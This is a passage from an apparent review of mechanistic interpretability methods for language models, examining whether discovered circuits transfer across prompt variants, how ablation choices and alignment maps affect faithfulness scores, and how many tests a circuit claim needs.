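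Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well. This is true of the heads, but the three-step algorithm cannot explain why the model prefers "Mary" when both names repeat. The order of the names may partly explain it. The model did better when "Mary" came first, and Previous Token head 2.2 attended mostly to whichever name came first.

Another early test, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), focused on the worst cases. It paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted prompts. For each of the million pairs, it replaced everything outside the circuit with its value on the corrupted prompt, then measured the KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's next-token predictions, which is zero if the predictions are identical. The mean was 5.15 and the maximum 14.64. In the worst case, the prompt described Sean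 giving a basketball to someone, and the model's top prediction was "Tiffany" while the circuit's was "them".

They suspected that romantic objects such as kisses and necklaces activate parts of the model outside the circuit. But four of the ten worst pairs involve a basketball. In all ten, a man gives something to a woman, while all three names in the corrupted prompt are usually men's names. The model may therefore carry gender information outside the circuit, and the corrupted prompt replaces it.

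When the corrupted prompts had the same object and place as the originals, the mean divergence fell to 0.59, although the worst case was still more than 15 standard deviations above that mean. Much of the divergence in the main test therefore came from the choice of ablation. A circuit can pass the test. On a different task, choosing a plausible end year for an event that began in, for example, 1694, the circuit's top answer matched the model's even in the ten worst cases.

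uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did not look for new circuits on the prompts where the old one failed, so their results can't show whether the model does something different there. Later researchers added that step and ran the new circuits on the old prompts as well. For example, Rai and colleagues also inserted a sentence about Mary. In GPT-2 small, the circuit from ordinary prompts scored 0.61 on these prompts, slightly better than the 0.56 of the circuit from the prompts themselves. In the other direction, the scores were 0.55 and 0.73. The ordinary circuit did not outperform the model this time, probably because its edges apply to every position in the prompt and so cannot single out the second "John".

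### Different edges, same behaviour

Makou and colleagues changed only how common the words in the prompt were. In their main task, which was copying, each prompt had five unrelated words, a target word, ten distractors, and then the first five words again, and the model was supposed to output the target. In each of four frequency bands, the most common word was about 3.5 times as frequent as the rarest. All the words were lowercase, and their lengths had the same distribution in every band. In a fifth, control condition, more frequent words were more likely to appear.

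They used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Their discovery method, ACDC, removes each edge if ablating it barely changes the output. They ran it on three independent samples for each model and condition, giving 75 circuits.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 42% | 39% |
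| 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 92% | 90% |
| 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 88% | 86% |

In the largest model, circuits from different bands overlap by 0.37, almost as much as circuits from the same band (0.39), and accuracy falls by at most 3 percentage points on other bands. The low overlap between bands is therefore weak evidence that the model copies rare and common words differently.

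Makou and colleagues also tested the edges found in only one condition's circuits. They added these edges to the ones common to all five conditions and measured how much accuracy rose. The gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the edges' own band. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that was missing with the common edges alone. Makou and colleagues call this pattern "phantom specialization" because the circuits look specialized but do not behave that way.

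The averages don't show that transfer was asymmetric. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, circuits from the two lower bands scored 92.1% on the higher bands, but circuits from the higher bands scored only 71.7% on the lower ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the low-frequency circuits being larger. When they repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement, where low-frequency circuits were not consistently larger, transfer was again high, but the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. Their explanation is plausible, but it means that some high-frequency circuits lack edges that matter for rarer words.

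They also copied the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied values at least 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the result is from the layer where copying worked best, which in two of these models was the last layer. At that point the stream holds a nearly finished answer, which would transfer even if the model had computed it differently in each band.

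#### Source-level and edge-level evaluation

Suppose a discovery method selects only one edge from head 5.5, the edge to head 8.6. An edge-level evaluation keeps the normal value on that edge and corrupts head 5.5's other outgoing edges. A source-level evaluation keeps the normal values on all of head 5.5's outgoing edges, including those the method rejected.

Makou and colleagues used both methods to score the edges common to all five conditions. Source-level accuracy was higher by 0.22 in the smallest model and by 0.85 in the largest, on a scale from 0 to 1. A circuit that lacks most of the edges it needs can therefore look nearly complete under source-level evaluation, which they say most circuit studies use. In a transfer test, this evaluation can also make a circuit appear to work on other prompts when the performance depends on the rejected edges.

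#### A control with two mechanisms

High transfer would mean little if the test could not detect a real difference, so Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model had to copy a word from earlier in the prompt or ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorized table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating attention heads in the later layers impaired only copying, while ablating MLP blocks there impaired only the memorized answers.

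They ran the same tests on these six models. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21 and were 58% accurate on the other rule, close to the 50% expected from guessing between the two rules' answers. Adding edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The test can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small models built to have them.

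Makou and colleagues acknowledge that this result does not show the test would detect competing mechanisms in ordinary pretrained models. Their other results cover one model family, two tasks and one kind of variation. Their edges combine all positions in the prompt, so the test could miss two bands using the same edge at different positions. On the copying task, a small advantage on a circuit's own band remained in all five models (between 0.016 and 0.029), and whether it is real depends on the choice of ablation.

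### Low transfer between versions of a task

Rai and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion after writing 32 variants of four tasks and comparing 136 pairs across GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred in both directions.

| Task | Both directions | One direction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
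| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **43** | **86** | **7** |

Some failures are large. With eight boxes in the prompt, Qwen's circuit for questions about the first box scored only 0.27 on questions about the eighth, while the circuit for questions about the eighth box scored 0.93 on them.

The two failures among the addition pairs are shortfalls of about 0.03 or less, which exceed the noise floor but would hardly matter for most purposes. With a tolerance of 0.05, all the addition pairs would transfer in both directions. The failures among GPT-2's indirect-object pairs are larger, ranging from 0.13 to 0.33.

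The noise floor also covers only variation from the choice of test prompts. It omits variation from finding the circuits again on new samples, which Makou and colleagues measured with three samples per condition. Some one-way failures may therefore be due to the particular sample used to find the circuit. But the rule is too lenient about circuits that outperform the model. It would count Nainani and colleagues' ratio of 1.29 as a successful transfer.

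### Whether the two studies conflict

The two studies agree on copying tasks. Sequence completion is also a copying task, and all nine of its pairs transferred in both directions. The studies disagree mainly about tasks and input changes that Makou and colleagues did not test. Replacing common words with rare ones does not change the steps of copying, but asking about the eighth box instead of the first, or adding a third person, may require additional or different steps.

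Makou and colleagues mostly averaged over bands, while Rai and colleagues counted each direction separately. The asymmetry in the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia would probably count as a one-way failure under Rai and colleagues' stricter rule. Circuits in that model averaged 88% on their own bands, but the high-frequency circuits scored only 71.7% on rarer words.

The strongest evidence for different mechanisms is the seven pairs that failed in both directions. Three of these pairs, one in each model, compare prompts that use names with prompts that use letters. The letter prompts also repeat the word "Person" before every label and end with it. For a circuit that detects repeated words, that may matter more than the change of vocabulary, in which case these failures would not conflict with the results on word frequency.

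Both studies are evidence that edge overlap is a poor guide to function. In Rai and colleagues' data, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way. It was 0.45 for the seven pairs that failed both ways, which is still higher than the overlap between many interchangeable circuits in the largest Pythia model.

### Prompt families and stability

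When researchers don't know in advance which changes of wording matter, they can find a circuit for each prompt and group the prompts with similar circuits. According to Makou and colleagues, Franco and others (2026) did this for indirect-object prompts in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. The circuits fell into families that matched features of the template, such as the order of the names. The same Name Mover head could carry different signals in different families while keeping its general role, so circuits can share heads without performing the same computation.

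Franco and others did not run each family's circuits on the other families' prompts. Rai and colleagues ran this kind of test for name order in GPT-2 small. On prompts that mention John first, the circuit from Mary-first prompts scored 0.52, against 0.85 for the circuit from John-first prompts. On Mary-first prompts, the John-first circuit scored 0.55 and the Mary-first circuit 0.59. Since the Mary-first circuit was weak even on its own prompts, its low score on John-first prompts may only mean that it was a poor circuit.

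Rai and colleagues also grouped prompts automatically by which edges seemed most important for each. For the seven pairs that failed in both directions, the groups separated the two variants almost completely. For the other pairs, circuits from these groups were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups. The method can suggest which prompts to compare, but researchers still have to run the transfer test.

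In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) asked whether a model that uses similar circuits across a task also performs more consistently. Sun scored each edge by how much ablating it changed performance, then compared the edge rankings of pairs of subtasks. Addition in gemma-2-2b was split into 64 subtasks, one for each combination of number lengths from one to eight digits. With a rank correlation threshold of 0.6, the subtasks fell into about five families, such as sums in which the first number is longer and sums in which the second is.

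Swapping the two numbers does not change a sum, so a model that had fully learned addition should do equally well either way. In some cases, gemma-2-2b's accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points between the two orders. The number of families depends heavily on the threshold. There is only one at 0.4, and most appear between 0.58 and 0.79.

Different circuits can be a good or bad sign, depending on whether the change to the input can change the answer. Adding parentheses to an expression that contains only "not" and a truth value never changes the answer, but Sun found that phi-1.5 used significantly different circuits when they were added, and its performance fell by 40%. Once "and" is allowed, parentheses can change the answer, so one would hope for different circuits. The model's performance was stable on those expressions.

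These results link circuit stability to accuracy without showing that one causes the other. They also compare only edge importance, and Sun accepts that two different circuits could carry out the same algorithm. Running each circuit on the other subtasks would show whether the families compute different things.

### What a failure shows

When a circuit fails on prompts that a claim covers, the right way to repair the claim depends on the rest of the transfer table and on how the full model behaves. If the model gets the new prompts wrong, a good circuit should make the same mistakes.

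| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The new circuit works on both kinds of prompts, and the old one only on its own | The old circuit lacks parts that the new prompts need |
| Each circuit works only on its own kind | The model may switch mechanism |
| No circuit works on the new prompts | The discovery method failed there, or the circuits are too small |
| The old circuit clearly outperforms the model | The ablation is helping the circuit |

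The first result usually shows that the account was prompt-bound. For example, when "Mary" is repeated, the circuit needs extra edges, but the same heads remain important, so the account only needs to include more of their inputs. But a circuit that works on both kinds of prompts may also combine two mechanisms, as with the mixture of addition and entity binding. To check, researchers can ablate the new circuit's extra edges and see whether performance drops only on the new prompts.

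When two circuits found on different kinds of prompts each fail on the other's prompts, the model may be switching mechanisms, or each circuit may have captured a different part of one larger mechanism. Transfer scores alone can't distinguish these two cases. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on prompts with names scored 0.56 on prompts with letters, where the letter circuit scored 0.83. The letter circuit scored 0.60 on prompts with names, where the name circuit scored 0.73. Both circuits fail to transfer fully, but each still recovers more than half of the model's performance on the other's prompts.

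Researchers could adapt Makou and colleagues' control to test whether the model switches mechanism between name and letter prompts. In the full model, they could ablate the edges that appear only in the name circuit, and separately those that appear only in the letter circuit. If the model switches mechanism, each ablation should hurt performance on one kind of prompt and largely spare the other. If both ablations hurt performance on both kinds, the circuits are probably parts of the same mechanism. If neither has much effect, backup heads may be compensating, or the edges may be noise.

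Evidence of a switch would be stronger if researchers also identified what triggers it. They could add "Person" before each name, or remove it from before each letter. If the repeated word makes the model rely on the letter circuit even when the prompt contains names, the account should include that word as a variable.

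## Testing a circuit under other interventions

A circuit account can hold on every prompt that a claim covers and still be wrong about what happens when someone changes the network's activations. The evidence for the two-signal equation, for example, comes from one kind of change: Wang and colleagues replaced the whole output of the S-Inhibition heads with their output on other prompts. Before claiming more, a researcher has to decide which other internal changes the account should predict. It doesn't have to predict all of them, since an account of how GPT-2 small chooses between two names is not false because the model outputs gibberish when someone replaces the activations in half its layers with random numbers. But the account should at least predict what happens when its variables take other values that occur on real prompts, or values in between.

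### What each ablation removes

| Replacement for a component's output | What it removes | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | everything, including what is the same on every prompt | whether later layers need this output at all |
| Average over reference prompts | what varies across those prompts | whether later layers need what is specific to this prompt |
| Value from another prompt (resampling) | the same, but it adds the other prompt's information | whether the answer changes with that information |
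| Original value plus random noise | more of the information as the noise grows | how much distortion the behaviour tolerates |

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) argue in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the choice of ablation partly determines the task a circuit must perform. Wang and colleagues' averages preserve the information that a name should come next, so a circuit that passes under mean ablation may leave out whatever produces that information, but would have to include it under zero ablation.

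Miller and colleagues' clearest evidence comes from a tiny transformer whose correct circuit was known because a compiler had written its weights from a known program. At each position, the program outputs the share of tokens so far that are the letter x. One edge runs from the input to an attention head, which uses only the position of each token from it. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resampling this edge changes nothing, while zeroing it breaks the program. The edge therefore belongs in the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling. Earlier researchers had tested three automatic discovery methods that relied on resampling, compared the results with the zero-ablation circuit, and concluded that the methods failed on this model. When Miller and colleagues adapted the methods to work on edges and compared the results with the resampling circuit, all three recovered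 it perfectly.

An account of this head is deeper if it predicts the results of both ablations. The claim that the head uses this edge only for token positions predicts both, whereas the claim that the edge is important holds under only one.

### How much the scores moved

Miller and colleagues also measured how the faithfulness of the indirect-object circuit depends on the details of the test. Wang and colleagues had reported 87% faithfulness, using mean ablation on whole heads and treating each token position separately.

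| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | much higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Resample instead of using an average | lower |
| Stop distinguishing between token positions | lower |
| Compute the average from more reference prompts | higher |
| Use only prompts that mention the subject first | higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | much higher |

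The first change is the most troubling. Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as a set of edges, so ablating edges tests their hypothesis more directly, and on that test the circuit scores higher than the full model. The last change affects only how the results are averaged. If the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1, the circuit recovers 89% of the total but an average of 138% per prompt.

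Scores also varied widely between prompts under a single method. A few reached tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the model's own logit difference was close to zero on those prompts. The circuit matches the model on average partly because overshoots and undershoots cancel out.

These results are from 2024, and *FlyHack* and Makou and colleagues later found similar sensitivity in other models. Mechanistic Validity's *A04 — Woodward Interventionism* proposes measuring this sensitivity by ranking the components by importance under zero, mean, resampling and noise ablation, then computing how much each component's rank varies. The page treats high variation as a failure of invariance. That seems too strict, since in the compiled transformer the two ablations disagree about the edge and both results are correct. High variation is better evidence that researchers need to state which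 information the claim is about.

### Dose-response curves

An ablation compares an intact component with a disrupted one, and a dose-response test adds intermediate levels of disruption. Mechanistic Validity suggests adding noise at 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times the standard deviation of the component's activations and measuring how far the logit difference falls at each level. It interprets a smooth, steady decline as evidence that the causal relationship is invariant, and a sudden drop or a reversal as a sign that the relationship is fragile or confounded. It offers no data for either interpretation, and both need qualifying.

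A stable relationship can include a sudden drop. Attention heads pass their scores through a function called softmax, which turns differences between scores into shares of attention. Suppose a head attends only to "Mary" and "John", and the score for "Mary" is higher by $d$. The share that goes to "Mary" is $1/(1+e^{-d})$. If $d$ is 4, the share is 0.98. Halving $d$ lowers the share only to 0.88, but reducing $d$ to 0 lowers it to 0.50. An account that includes softmax predicts this uneven drop, so the drop doesn't make the account less invariant, though a drop it didn't predict would count against it.

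A smooth decline in the logit difference as noise increases also doesn't show that the component plays the role described in the account. Before each head or MLP block reads the residual stream, the model rescales the stream to a standard size. Large noise in one component therefore shrinks everything else in the stream, and may lower the logit difference even if the component carries nothing relevant. In Woodward's terms, the noise is not an intervention on the component's information, because it affects the outcome by another route. Researchers can check for this by adding equally large noise to a component that is irrelevant according to the account. A reversal, where more noise does less damage, doesn't necessarily count against the account either, because other heads may compensate once the damage is large enough.

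A sharper version of the test changes one signal by known amounts and compares the results with a prediction. Let $k$ multiply the position signal from the S-Inhibition heads while the name signal keeps its original value. The two-signal equation, with its constant, becomes

$$Y = 1.27 + 2.31k$$

and predicts a logit difference of 3.35 at $k = 0.9$ and 2.43 at $k = 0.5$. If the measured value stayed near 3.5 until $k$ fell below 0.5 and then collapsed, the equation would be right at its original six points and wrong between them. It would then resemble the Goodmanized law of free fall more than Galileo's. A better account would include the threshold and say what sets it.

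### Interchange intervention accuracy

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which a network and an explicit algorithm give the same output. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, define it over every ordered pair of inputs. In slightly simpler notation, if there are $N$ possible inputs,

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{b}\sum_{s}\mathbf{1}\left[A(b,s) = M(b,s)\right]$$

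Here $b$ is the base input and $s$ is the source input. $A(b,s)$ is the algorithm's output on $b$ when one of its variables is set to the value it has on $s$. $M(b,s)$ is the network's output when the researcher makes the matching swap of activations. The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't.

A network that adds three digits, $a + b + c$, might first compute $S = a + b$. If the base input is 2, 3, 4 and the source input is 6, 1, 8, replacing the base's $S$ with the source's changes it from 5 to 7, and this hypothesis predicts that the output will change from 9 to 11. The 1,000 possible inputs give 1,000,000 ordered pairs of base and source.

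In some pairs, both inputs have the same $S$. Of the 100 combinations of $a$ and $b$, one gives $S = 0$, two give $S = 1$, and so on up to ten for $S = 9$, then back down to one for $S = 18$. The number of ways for two combinations to match is

$$1^2 + 2^2 + \cdots + 9^2 + 10^2 + 9^2 + \cdots + 1^2 = 670$$

out of 10,000, or 6.7%. In these pairs the predicted output equals the original one, so the swap is not a testing intervention. If the network adds correctly, a researcher who swapped activations with no effect at all would still score 6.7%. Copying activations that hold the finished total would score 10%, because the result matches the prediction whenever both inputs have the same $c$.

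The score is hard to interpret without subtracting this share. If the network is right on all the pairs that test nothing, an overall score of 0.50 means it is right on $(0.50 - 0.067)/(1 - 0.067)$, or 46%, of the remaining pairs. The correction is small here but large for a variable with only two values. If the two values are equally common, half the pairs test nothing, and a score of 0.75 means the network is right on only half of the remaining pairs.

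An average can also hide a gap in the range of invariance. If the swap failed for every source with $S = 18$ but worked for all the others, the score would still be 99%, since only one combination in a hundred gives that sum. Reporting the score separately for each value of $S$ would reveal such a gap. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) points out that interchange interventions use only values that real inputs produce. Even a perfect score therefore covers only whole numbers from 0 to 18, and doesn't show what the network would do with $S = 7.5$ or $S = 25$. For a language model, researchers can't run every pair of inputs, so the score also depends on how many pairs they sample.

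### Many explanations that pass

Méloux and colleagues asked whether a circuit or an algorithm that gets a perfect score is the only one that does. They trained networks on XOR, a function of two inputs that is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and used networks small enough to check exhaustively. A network could compute XOR by checking for "at least one, but not both", or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These two algorithms have different intermediate steps.

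In one network with two hidden layers of three neurons, 85 different circuits reproduced the XOR function perfectly on their own. For each circuit, the researchers looked for ways to label the neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations. They found 45,543 such explanations, an average of 535.8 per circuit. They also took two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables. Both algorithms reached a perfect interchange score, in a total of 159 different placements.

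When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed.

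XOR is an easy test to pass, however, because a rival algorithm has few chances to fail on it. Apart from a little random noise, it has only four inputs, and so 16 ordered pairs of inputs, compared with a million for the three-digit sum. The result still shows how large the equivalence class of a circuit account can be. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the smallest circuit would solve the problem, because one extra node is a poor reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

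### Maps that fit any algorithm

In most networks, no single neuron holds a variable like $S$. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. They swap one or more coordinates between runs, convert the result back into activations, and let the network continue. The usual method, distributed alignment search, trains the map so that the network's outputs after each swap match the algorithm's. Researchers normally restrict the map to rotations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* notes that the map for a given network and algorithm need not be unique.

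Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any invertible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs it. They make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation would lead to each possible output.
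- The network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The proof relies on there being far more real numbers than inputs. A map can therefore rewrite the activations so that each coordinate alone identifies the whole input. After a swap, one coordinate identifies the source and the others identify the base. No ordinary run produces that combination, so the map can convert it into any activation that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. There are enough such activations to assign a different one to each combination.

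In the three-digit example, the swap between 2, 3, 4 and 6, 1, 8 yields a combination that identifies both inputs, and the map converts it into an activation that makes the network output 11. This works just as well if the network adds $b$ and $c$ first. The prediction succeeds because someone built the right answers into the map, as in a lookup table.

The proof shows only that such maps exist, but the experiments found them by training. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and a simple algorithm for the indirect-object task. The algorithm's one variable records whether the giver is the first or the second of the two names. With a flexible non-linear map, interchange accuracy reached 100% on untrained models with random weights. In the 410-million-parameter model, a linear map's accuracy followed the model's improvement at the task much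 more closely than the non-linear map's did.

The dilemma in the paper's title is that linear maps can miss a variable that a network stores non-linearly, while flexible maps can find variables that the network doesn't use. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem decades earlier. They argued that ordinary physical objects implement almost any computation if the definition of implementation is loose enough.

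### Restricting the maps

Geiger and colleagues hold that whether a network implements an algorithm always depends on which class of maps is permitted. A common argument for linear maps is that later layers can easily read linearly available information, so a linear map is more likely to find the information the network uses.

Restricting the maps to linear ones does help to tell algorithms apart. Sutter and colleagues trained small networks to use one of two algorithms for the same logical task, then tested both algorithms on each network. With linear maps, the true algorithm scored about 100% in both networks, while its rival scored about 75% in one and 65% in the other. Half of the swaps left the predicted answer unchanged. If the rivals passed all of those, they passed only about 50% and 30% of the rest. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored close to 100%. The test favored linear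 maps, though, because training had placed the true algorithm's variables in specific neurons. Some small recurrent networks instead store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's length, and no linear map can separate the two.

Linear maps can also create variables that aren't in the network. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studied the carry in two-digit addition. In 27 + 64 = 91, the ones digits add to more than 9, so the tens digit goes up by one. Copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable in Llama-3.1-8B, but adding one small linear step on two coordinates made the swaps work.

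A simplified version shows how this can happen by accident. Let $u$ be 1 if the sum has a carry and −1 if it doesn't, and let $v$ be a separate direction in the activations that raises or lowers the answer. Suppose that changing $u$ alone has no effect on the answer. A linear map can use the coordinates

$$p = u, \qquad q = v - 5u$$

If a researcher replaces $p$ with its source value, keeps $q$, and converts back, $v$ changes by $5(u_s - u_b)$, where $u_s$ and $u_b$ are the source and base values of $u$. The change is −10 when the base has a carry and the source doesn't, as the algorithm predicts. But the 5 comes from the map, and if it were 3.5, "removing the carry" would subtract 7. In the real model, the researchers likewise used the carry to shift answers by amounts other than 10.

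Two further tests supported their diagnosis. First, they moved activations to points across the plane of the two coordinates and recorded the model's answers, as in a two-dimensional dose-response test. The direction that separated sums with and without a carry was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. In subject-verb number agreement, where the dependence is real, the two directions lined up. Second, they removed the plane, and accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average. If the model relied on the plane for carrying, removing it should have caused many more errors, unless other parts of the model compensated.

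A high score with a linear map is therefore better evidence than one with an unrestricted map, but it supports a claim to depth only if the swap intervenes on the variable itself. The swap for the carry did not, because it changed the answer through $v$, a route that the carry does not normally use.

### Requiring generalization

Another reply is to test the map on interventions unlike those used to train it. A lookup table should fail on these. Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another. The non-linear map failed on the 410-million-parameter model with random weights. On the trained model, it still aligned perfectly, and a linear map did reasonably well.

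Testing on new inputs rules out the most absurd result, but not every false one. In the experiments with two rival algorithms, the non-linear maps were also tested on new inputs, and both algorithms still passed. *Parasite Features* also reports success on held-out prompts. New examples of the same kind don't distinguish a variable that the network uses from one that the map has constructed.

The requirement is more useful when the new interventions differ in kind from those used in training. For the three-digit sum, a researcher could train the map on sources with $S$ up to 12 and test it on 13 to 18, or train it on whole swaps and test it on partial ones. An account that passes has been shown to be invariant over a wider range, so this reply preserves more of a claim to depth than the other two. But it extends the claim only to the kinds of change that researchers have tested.

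### Giving up uniqueness

Méloux and colleagues also consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation only has to predict and control behaviour, and that it doesn't matter if other explanations do so equally well. In physics, for example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe the same systems in different terms and give the same predictions.

Hitchcock and Woodward's account of depth fits this reply well, because a generalization's range of invariance doesn't shrink when another generalization has the same range. Finding 84 other perfect circuits doesn't make an account of the first one shallower, but it does mean that the first one isn't unique.

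But correct predictions aren't enough. With the right map, the indirect-object algorithm predicts the result of nearly every swap in a model with random weights, even though that model can't do the task and so has no behaviour for the algorithm to explain. The predictions succeed because the map was fitted to the algorithm's outputs. Predictions should count towards depth only if a researcher can specify the intervention without using the output it is supposed to produce, for example by scaling a signal or by fixing the map in advance on a different kind of data.

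It also matters whether the surviving explanations fully agree. In an appendix, Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of one XOR circuit. Two of them differ only in a single neuron, which outputs "P or Q" in one interpretation and copies P in the other. Here P is 1 unless both of the network's inputs are 1, and Q is 1 only if both are 0. The two interpretations disagree only when P is 0 and Q is 1, which no input produces. A researcher could still produce that combination by setting the two earlier neurons directly, and the neuron's response would show which interpretation holds more widely.

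## How many tests a circuit claim needs

An account of a circuit implies answers to indefinitely many what-if questions, but researchers can check only some of them. Each check gives an exact answer, so only the unchecked questions remain uncertain. If researchers choose which questions to check at random, they can put a limit on how often the account fails on the rest, but no finite number of successes shows that it never fails.

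### When every test succeeds

Suppose a researcher draws $n$ interventions at random from some distribution, and the account predicts every result correctly. If it failed on a share $p$ of that distribution, the chance of $n$ successes in a row would be $(1-p)^n$. Once that chance is below 5%, the researcher can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p$. This requires

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

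which is roughly $3/p$. A single failure raises the number by more than half.

| Failure rate below | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The bound covers only the distribution that the researcher sampled. If an account passes 299 tests on prompts from Wang and colleagues' 15 templates, we still have no bound on its failure rate for a sixteenth. Even within the 15, the bound limits only the average failure rate. If 100 names are equally common, each is the right answer on 1% of the prompts, so an account with a failure rate just under 1% could fail nearly every time the answer is "Mary".

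Only testing interventions should count. If half of the 59 are not, the bound on the failure rate is nearly 10%.

Estimating an average takes more tests than ruling out frequent failures. For any score between 0 and 1, *Certified Interventional Fidelity* gives a number of tests that is always enough to be 95% sure that the measured average is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one:

$$n \geq \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

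This is 738 tests for a margin of 0.05 and 18,445 for a margin of 0.01.

### Early hypothesis tests

In October 2024, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied statistical tests to six published circuits. Two of the circuits were in compiled transformers like the one that Miller and colleagues tested. Two more were in other small transformers: an induction circuit, which continues repeated text, and a circuit that predicts argument names in Python documentation. The last two, both in GPT-2 small, were the indirect-object circuit and the circuit for choosing a plausible end year. Three of the tests describe an ideal circuit:

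| Test | What an ideal circuit would show | Circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | the circuit and the full model outscore each other about equally often | both compiled circuits |
| Independence | without the circuit, the rest of the model's scores are unrelated to the full model's | both compiled circuits, induction |
| Minimality | every edge matters more than most edges on randomly added paths | both compiled circuits, induction, documentation |

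The two GPT-2 circuits failed all three tests. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges in the indirect-object circuit and about half of those in the end-year circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

These failures are more informative than the passes. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests if they don't detect a difference, which is more likely with less data. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often these two tests miss a real difference.

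Two further tests compare the circuit with 100 random ones and put the burden of proof on the circuit. To show with 95% confidence that it beats more than 90% of random circuits, it has to beat at least 96 of the 100. The indirect-object circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing up to 90% of the model's edges. This rules out luck, but it is a weak test because a random set of edges can easily miss one that the task needs.

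The other comparison measured the damage from removing the circuit. Strangely, for both GPT-2 circuits, replacing the whole model's activations with those from a corrupted prompt did less damage than replacing only the circuit's. The effect disappeared when the activations were replaced with zeros instead, so the paper concluded that this kind of test is not enough to judge a circuit.

### Guarantees against changes to the dataset

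A discovery method might have picked different edges if a few of the prompts had been different. *Certified Circuits*, from February 2026, offers a guarantee against this. The procedure works with any discovery method:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability $p_{del}$ and run the method on the rest.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component appears in the circuit.
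3. Keep a component if it clearly appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, and exclude it if it is clearly absent from more than $\tau$. Otherwise, abstain, which also leaves it out of the circuit.

The guarantee is that, with 99.9% confidence, every decision to keep or exclude a component would be the same for any dataset within $r$ edits of the original. An edit adds, removes or replaces one example.

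It works because the random deletions often remove the edited examples anyway. If someone edits $r$ examples, a run drops all of them with probability $p_{del}^r$, and the edits then make no difference to that run. The edits can therefore change at most a share $1-p_{del}^r$ of the votes. A component that started with more than $\tau$ of the votes still has a majority as long as $\tau-(1-p_{del}^r)$ is at least one half, so

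$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1.5-\tau)}{\ln p_{del}} \right\rfloor$$

Most of the image experiments used $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{del} = 0.6$. With these values, one edit can change at most 40% of the votes, which leaves at least 55%, but two edits can change up to 64%, so $r$ is 1.

This argument proves slightly less than the stated guarantee. After the edits, a component that the procedure kept would still have most of the votes, but perhaps not more than $\tau$ of them. If the whole procedure were rerun on the edited dataset, it might therefore abstain on that component.

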